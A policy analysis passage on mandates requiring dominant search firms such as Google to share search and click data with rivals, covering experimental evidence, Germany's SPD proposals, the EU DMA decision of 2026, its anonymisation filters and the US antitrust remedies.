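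Allcott and colleagues combined the two estimates to simulate sharing Google's search and click data with Bing. Google's share of the US desktop market stayed at 88.9 percent, to one decimal place, and the average user gained about one cent a year. Even when they assumed the strongest response to quality their data allowed, sharing mattered far less than removing the other obstacles to switching.

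Familiarity with Bing had a much larger effect. Of the Google users who accepted $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 33 percent chose to keep using it. When Allcott and colleagues simulated making Bing everyone's default for two weeks and then asking people to choose, Google's share fell by about 15 percentage points.

These results count against Klein and colleagues' conclusion that sharing is a "necessary condition" for competition in search. A third of the people who switched to Bing kept using it even though its data had not improved. Klein and colleagues suggest that a better algorithm is not enough, because Google's share barely moved after Microsoft added ChatGPT to Bing in 2023. But this could equally mean that people do not notice when a search engine they never use gets better.

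Allcott and colleagues call the part of their simulation about data more speculative than the rest, because they had to extrapolate from new queries to all others. The simulation also covers only Google and Bing. Bing already has a lot of data and Microsoft's money, while the mandate is meant above all to help companies that have neither.

### Who is on the steep part of the curve?

If a leader already has more data than it can use well while its rivals have too little, diminishing returns can mean that it would lose little by sharing, yet its data advantage can still protect it. The experiments suggest that this depends on the rival.

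As a rough calculation, suppose that Google has eight times as many records as Bing and a thousand times as many as a start-up, and that it gives each a 4 percent sample. Bing's data would grow by about a third, which is less than half a doubling, while the start-up's would grow 41-fold, or more than five doublings. If each doubling improves results by the same amount, as in Allcott and colleagues' estimates, the start-up would gain about 13 times as much as Bing. Sharing could therefore improve a small search engine a lot but do little for Bing, Google's closest competitor.

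This calculation treats all records alike, but a random sample does not help equally with every query. If each record has a 4 percent chance of selection, a query that people made n times appears in the sample at least once with probability 1 − 0.96ⁿ.

| Times people made the query | Average copies in a 4% sample | Chance of at least one copy, 4% sample | Chance of at least one copy, 10% sample |
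|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 4% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 34% | 65% |
| 50 | 2 | 87% | 99% |
| 100 | 4 | 98% | over 99.9% |

A query that people made 10 times is missing from about two-thirds of such samples. When it does appear, it usually appears only once, which is little evidence of which result most people want. The samples are most informative about common queries, for which even Cliqz had enough data.

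The table somewhat overstates the problem, because search engines also learn from similar queries. Cliqz's algorithm did this, and a spell-checker trained on many examples of dropped double letters can correct the same mistake in a word that wasn't in its data. How much this helps is uncertain. When Allcott and colleagues allowed for learning across queries, their estimates changed little.

A regulator could ask for a larger share of rare queries than of common ones. But rare queries are the most likely to contain a person's name or address, so this would make anonymisation harder. Prüfer's closed server would handle this problem better than direct transfers between companies.

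### Is data what holds back rivals in AI?

The International Center for Law & Economics, a US research institute critical of tougher competition enforcement, denies that data are a barrier to entry. It argues in *From Data Myths to Data Reality* that if they were, any improvement an established company makes would also count as a barrier. It also points to companies that succeeded with less data than their rivals. Google overtook Yahoo, and TikTok grew despite competition from Instagram. OpenAI, then little known, released the first successful chatbot before Google or Meta could, although Meta had perhaps the world's largest collection of real conversations.

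Prüfer and Schottmüller give the best reply to the first argument. A rival can hire a leader's engineers and learn what they know, but the leader still has its records. A duty to share those records would not stop anyone from improving a product. The Yahoo example is also weak, because Yahoo had no comparable data advantage for Google to overcome. Yahoo sorted websites by hand in the 1990s, and Klein and colleagues say that Google began to use click logs only in 2001.

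OpenAI's success is harder to explain away. In 2023, according to the institute, ChatGPT had about ten times as many visitors as Google's Bard. Google's models have since joined the leading group, but ChatGPT has kept growing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put its weekly users at more than 800 million in October 2025. In its "DevDay 2026 Recap" of September 2026, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in all. It reached that number without Google's search logs. According to the institute, companies like OpenAI train their models largely on publicly available data. Evidently, a company did not need feedback data from an existing service to enter this market.

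In AI, money and computing power mattered more than data. Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI, a sum few start-ups can raise. Mayer-Schönberger writes in an IMF article that AI is "turbocharging the feedback effect", but he also says that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon dominate AI computing capacity and that large platforms can buy whatever they lack. A start-up that received a sample of Google's click data would still have to pay for computing power.

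A company can enter the market by building on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, without collecting the training data or paying for the original training. It still needs computing power to serve its customers, and it depends on someone else continuing to pay for new models. The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading closed ones.

Data from users may matter more once a chatbot is in use. If someone rephrases a question or rejects code, the company learns where its model failed, much as Google learned from corrected spellings. OpenAI now collects records of these reactions from far more people than a new competitor could. The experiments on search did not measure how much such records improve a chatbot, so it is unclear whether they give OpenAI a lasting lead or whether additional records lose value as quickly as additional data on common search queries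 does.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, testified in 2025 in the US case against Google that OpenAI had asked for access to Google's search technology and that Google had refused. A chatbot needs a search engine to find facts more recent than its training data. OpenAI wanted search results to use in its answers, whereas the mandate would give it records of what people had searched for and clicked.

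If conversations turn out to be as valuable for chatbots as clicks are for search, the mandate would apply to OpenAI too. OpenAI's records would be much harder to share safely than Google's, because people describe their health, work and relationships to a chatbot in full sentences, and removing users' names would not make those conversations anonymous.

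## Which governments and courts have adopted data sharing?

No government or court has required firms to share more data as their market share grows. The EU and a US federal court have each ordered Google to share search data with competitors, and Google is challenging both orders. Germany's Social Democratic Party (SPD) made a broader duty to share data its official policy in 2019, but the German parliament passed a much weaker law.

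### The German "Data for All" law

Andrea Nahles, then leader of the SPD, proposed compulsory data sharing in the newspaper *Handelsblatt* on 13 August 2018, the day the *Foreign Affairs* essay appeared online. According to *Opening Internet Monopolies to Competition with Data Sharing Mandates* (Biancotti and Ciocca, 2019), she wanted every digital company that exceeded a size threshold to make a representative sample of its user data public.

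Most of what is known about Mayer-Schönberger's part in this comes from *Advancing legal rules mandating data sharing to ensure innovation*, a University of Oxford case study written for Britain's national assessment of research. The assessment rewards universities for influence outside academia, so Oxford had a reason to claim as much influence as it could. According to the case study, Nahles and her staff asked Mayer-Schönberger and Ramge for advice in autumn 2018, and several meetings followed. Mayer-Schönberger and the competition economist Justus Haucap then wrote a paper on the main elements of a "Data for All" law and gave it to the party in December. The SPD's head of media policy confirmed in a letter that Mayer-Schönberger's work had influenced the party's position.

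The University of Oxford also credits these contacts with moving Nahles from data portability to compulsory sharing. But it cites as evidence her August article, which she published before the meetings. She may have taken the idea from the German edition of the book, which was already out, or from elsewhere. *The Economist*, for example, had suggested in January 2018 that leading technology companies should sell rivals access to some of their data. The meetings probably did more to shape the details than to persuade her.

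In February 2019 Nahles repeated Mayer-Schönberger's argument about the feedback effect in *Digitaler Fortschritt durch ein Daten-für-Alle-Gesetz*, but she proposed different rules. Only companies that dominate a market would have to share data, whereas his threshold was 10 percent, and her paper contained no sliding scale. The law would list the areas it covers, such as internet search and online shopping, and a company active in both would share the data from each separately. Anyone could request the data through an API, including individuals and organisations that do not compete with the company.

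The party conference adopted a revised version that December. The SPD's *Daten teilen für digitalen Fortschritt* (2019) limited the recipients to companies that work in the same industry or develop products for it, and to public and civil-society organisations. It also increased the amount of data to be shared, so that competitors would receive, as far as possible, the same quantity and quality of data as the dominant company has. A state agency would identify data-driven markets, perhaps with an index, and run and monitor the exchange. This is closer to Prüfer's plan than to Mayer-Schönberger's.

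The SPD was then the junior partner in a coalition with the Christian Democrats. In January 2021 parliament passed the Tenth Amendment to the German Competition Act. Under it, a dominant company that refuses another company access to data may be abusing its position, but only under certain conditions. A competitor therefore has to ask for data, be refused and then show that the refusal was abusive. The SPD had argued against relying on such procedures, pointing out that the EU's case against Google Shopping took seven years. In its data strategy, published the same month as the amendment passed, the government promised only to examine whether sharing should become compulsory in data-driven markets.

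The Oxford Internet Institute nevertheless presents the amendment as a reflection of Mayer-Schönberger's ideas. His main link to it is the Commission on Competition Law 4.0, an expert group that advised the economics ministry. He met the group and spoke several times with its chair. The group's September 2019 report discussed Nahles's proposal at length, but the University of Oxford does not claim that the group recommended it. Mayer-Schönberger also led the work on data in the Digitalrat, a ten-member council that advised Chancellor Angela Merkel's government. Its advice was confidential, so outsiders cannot tell what difference he made there.

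### The Peterson Institute's version

Claudia Biancotti, an economist at the Bank of Italy, and Paolo Ciocca, a commissioner at Italy's stock exchange regulator, wrote their paper for the Peterson Institute for International Economics in Washington. They wanted market leaders to share anonymous user data with competitors and universities. They argued that few smaller companies can afford leading AI researchers, so data given only to companies might go unused.

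Biancotti and Ciocca also answer the objection that additional data soon stop being useful. Returns may diminish for a single task, such as detecting people in photographs, but the same photographs can later help a system learn a harder task that takes many more examples, such as recognising what those people are doing. A company with a huge collection may therefore reach the harder tasks first. The argument is fair for companies that keep finding new uses for their data, but it does little to show that more data protect Google's lead in ordinary search.

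They were more worried about privacy than Mayer-Schönberger and Ramge. They thought no available method could reliably anonymise very detailed records, and they would have excluded some data altogether, such as the locations that apps record. They also rejected asking users for consent, because the people who agreed would not be typical, and only the leader would have the complete data needed to measure that bias. Their mandate would start small and expand as anonymisation improved, not as a company's market share grew.

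### Google's first data programme in Europe

Article 6(11) of the Digital Markets Act (DMA) is the European rule closest to Mayer-Schönberger's proposal. It requires a gatekeeper that runs a search engine to give other search engines, on request, "ranking, query, click and view data" on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The gatekeeper must anonymise any personal data. The article currently binds only Google, which Wolters Kluwer's *Rolling with the Punches* (2026) identifies as the only gatekeeper designated for search.

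The University of Oxford traces the DMA to the German debate, but it documents no contact between Mayer-Schönberger and the EU officials who drafted it. In its 2020 data strategy, the European Commission preferred voluntary sharing and supported compulsory sharing only in specific circumstances. Article 6(11) resembles Prüfer and Argenton's narrower proposal for search engines at least as much as the progressive mandate.

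Google began offering a dataset in March 2024, the day before the obligation took effect. PPC Land, an online advertising trade publication, describes the programme in its account of the Commission's full decision. Google included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same text in the previous 13 months. This threshold removed 90 to 100 percent of distinct queries but only 30 to 40 percent of total search volume, because popular queries account for so many searches. DuckDuckGo, a search engine that competes on privacy, complained in 2024 that about 99 percent of queries were missing.

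The remaining data mostly covered common queries, for which Cliqz needed little help in the experiment by Klein and colleagues. The data also arrived four and a half months old on average and included only totals and averages. A company with annual search revenue between €50 million and €500 million would have paid about €3.3 million for each full quarterly dataset. Google excluded AI chatbots. By 2026 it had one licensee, which had bought only a sample.

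In *Searches with words used by under 50 people won't reach Google rivals*, Rijo (2026) quotes Damien Desfontaines, a privacy engineer who helped the Commission write the new rules. Desfontaines mainly blamed Google's anonymisation method, and thought a company with its expertise "could have done much better if they wanted to".

### The July 2026 decision

On 16 July 2026 the European Commission issued a binding decision on how Google must comply. The decision neither found that Google had broken the law nor imposed a fine. The Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, a set of questions and answers named after Google's parent company, explains the main rules.

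AI chatbots qualify if they offer search. An applicant needs at least 50,000 monthly users of its search service in the EU. It must also have offered search there for two years or, if it is less than two years old, have raised more than €50 million. These conditions exclude the smallest start-ups, which would gain most from additional data. The Commission accepts this, according to PPC Land, and suggests that larger recipients could supply better search results to companies below the limits.

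In principle, Google must share the kinds of data it uses to improve its own search engine, subject to anonymisation. The data include what people typed, which results they saw and in what order, what they clicked and roughly how long they stayed. They also cover AI Overviews and AI Mode, the AI-written answers within Google Search. The decision leaves the terms for data from Gemini, Google's chatbot, to later talks.

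Before releasing a record, Google has to put it through several filters:

- It removes account names, IP addresses, exact times and anything else that directly links queries to a user.
- It checks every word, name, address and number in the query, and withholds the record unless more than 50 signed-in users have searched for each of them.
- It withholds unusually long queries.
- It checks that at least 1,000 signed-in users that day shared the same region, language and type of device. If not, it replaces the region with the country, and if the group is still too small, it withholds the record.

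The second filter makes the greatest difference. Only one person may ever have typed the exact query "vegan wedding cake without almonds delivered Sunday". Google's old method would have withheld it, but the new method can release it because each word is common. The Commission estimates that this filter removes only 10 to 20 percent of distinct queries. A random 4 percent sample of the kind Mayer-Schönberger suggested would miss 96 percent of the queries that people made only once.

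The filters still remove some of the data that a search engine learns from. If Google corrects a misspelling that too few people have made, competitors can receive the corrected query but not the misspelling. They lose the pair of misspelling and correction that a spell-checker learns from, although they would still receive common misspellings.

Google must deliver the data in daily batches, at least seven days after people made the searches. It can charge for the additional cost of sharing plus a limited return on the capital required. It may add a margin in exceptional cases, for example when the recipient is as large as a gatekeeper, but never for small and medium-sized companies. Each recipient can receive data for up to five years. It must keep the data in a separate, secure system, delete them after 13 months, and pass an independent audit before getting access and every year afterwards.

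Recipients may use the data only to improve search. A chatbot company could use them to find better web pages for its answers, but not for advertising or to train the general-purpose model that writes those answers. These limits, which were not in the original mandate, make the decision much less useful to a company that wants to challenge Google in AI more broadly.

The preparation also shows how much work a regulator may have to do. Before the decision, the Commission sent Google 32 formal requests for information. In March 2025 it asked for one week of Irish search data but did not get effective access until July. It then found inconsistencies in the data and received a corrected set in September. This is much heavier supervision than Mayer-Schönberger and Ramge had in mind, and it supports Bertschek and colleagues' warning that such checks would be hard.

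### Could the data still identify people?

Google mainly objects that the filters do not make the data anonymous. It argues that common words can identify someone in combination, and that a contract cannot fix this. In April 2026 it told *Politico* that its security team had taken less than two hours to link queries in the draft dataset, some on sensitive subjects such as pregnancy, to named users.

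The Commission replied that Google had spent at least two months on its tests, with 10 to 15 engineers and outside experts. They already knew the data and worked without the security controls that recipients must have. According to PPC Land, the Commission also found that Google had picked worst cases and had not shown that an attacker could find a chosen person or identify large numbers of people. The Commission's experts tried to work out which queries came from the same user. They were right as little as 10 percent of the time for queries on similar subjects in groups of 1,000. Google found an error in their report, which gave a success rate of 20 percent for very similar queries in groups of 5,000. The correct figure was about 50 percent.

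Neither side's tests are independent. The Commission has a good case that mass identification would be difficult, but a determined employee might still be able to recognise a few people. Some of Google's criticism concerned weaker rules than the final ones. The April draft required groups of only 50 for location, language and device, and the Commission raised this to 1,000 after the consultation.

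The consultation is a poor guide to public opinion. The Commission found that Google had contacted more than 60 outside parties, including academics and industry associations. At least 30 of them responded or contacted the Commission, mostly with views similar to Google's, and Google confirmed that it had paid several respondents to take part.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy authorities, commented on the April draft. Its chair, Talus (2026), welcomed several of the filters in a letter to the Commission but said that the comments were not a general endorsement. The board accepted that contracts could reduce a small remaining risk, provided that changes to the data removed most of the risk first. It was concerned that including chatbots could make it easier to identify people, and it warned that the method might not be sufficient for other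 kinds of data. The decision is therefore not a ready-made template for the economy-wide mandate that Mayer-Schönberger and Ramge wanted.

Google also calls the order an expropriation, because competitors could copy its results and imitate its algorithms. The decision forbids recipients from systematically replicating the results, and the seven-day delay makes copying less useful for news. Auditors would have to detect subtler forms of imitation.

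On 29 September 2026 Google took the Commission to court in Luxembourg. It also asked the court to suspend the order in the meantime, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). Google says the order could cause irreversible harm, according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026). The argument has some force, since a court could order competitors to delete the data but could not undo a leak. Unless the court suspends the order, Google must start sharing data in January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

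### The US order against Google

In the United States, a court ordered data sharing in an ordinary antitrust case. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying companies such as Apple to make it the default search engine. On 2 September 2025 he ordered Google to share some search data with "qualified competitors", meaning companies that plan to compete in search, meet security standards and pose no risk to national security.

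The data Google must share include part of its web index and records of how people interact with search results, but no advertising data. Some of the records come from Glue, Google's log of queries and users' responses to the results. PPC Land reports that Google has to provide data at marginal cost, meaning the cost of supplying them. The remedies last six years and also require Google to supply search results to qualified competitors. Search results are closer than click records to what OpenAI had asked Google for.

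The US case shows that conduct rules, which Mayer-Schönberger and Ramge had dismissed as a remedy, can lead to data sharing if a data-rich company has also broken the law. But the order came almost five years after the government sued in October 2020, and a company that gained the same advantage without illegal contracts would not have to share anything.

Mehta banned exclusive contracts, but he declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser or to ban it from paying for default placement. Allowing these payments could seriously weaken the remedy. If Allcott and colleagues are right that familiarity matters far more than data, Google can give its rivals better data and still keep most of its users by paying to be the search engine they see first.

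Google gave notice of appeal on 16 January 2026 and was still pursuing the appeal in September, so a higher court could narrow or overturn the data-sharing order.

### Comparison with the 2018 proposal

| | 2018 proposal | SPD resolution, 2019 | EU decision, 2026 | US order, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10% of a market | Dominance in a data-driven market | Gatekeeper status in search | Illegal monopoly |
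| Proportion | A few percent, rising with market share | Ideally as much as the leader has | All records that pass the filters | Specified datasets |
| Type of data | Any data the company systematically collects | Non-personal data and anonymised user preferences | Search queries, results, views and clicks | Search interactions and parts of the index |
| Recipients | Companies in the same market | Companies in the industry, public and civil-society bodies | Audited search engines and chatbots with search | Qualified competitors |
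| Price | Not specified | Not specified | Additional cost plus a limited return | Marginal cost |
| Permitted use | Any, but no passing on | Not specified | Improving search | Competing in search |
| Grows with market share? | Yes | No | No | No |

Germany's 2021 amendment applies only to dominant companies and does not specify how much data they must share, so the requirement does not grow with market share.

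The lack of a sliding scale would matter if Google began to lose users. If its share of European searches fell from 90 to 40 percent while the total number of searches stayed the same, the EU decision would still require it to share every record that passed the filters, so the amount shared would fall by a little more than half. If Google instead had to share a percentage of those records equal to one-tenth of its market share, that percentage would fall from 9 to 4, and the amount shared would fall by about four-fifths. Google's duty under the EU decision continues for as long as the Commission designates its search engine under the DMA.

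The EU decision also drops the random samples, so it loses the variety that Mayer-Schönberger and Ramge wanted. Every recipient in Europe can get the same Google records. This gives each competitor more data to learn from, but any bias in how Google's users search or in which results Google shows them could also affect all of its competitors.
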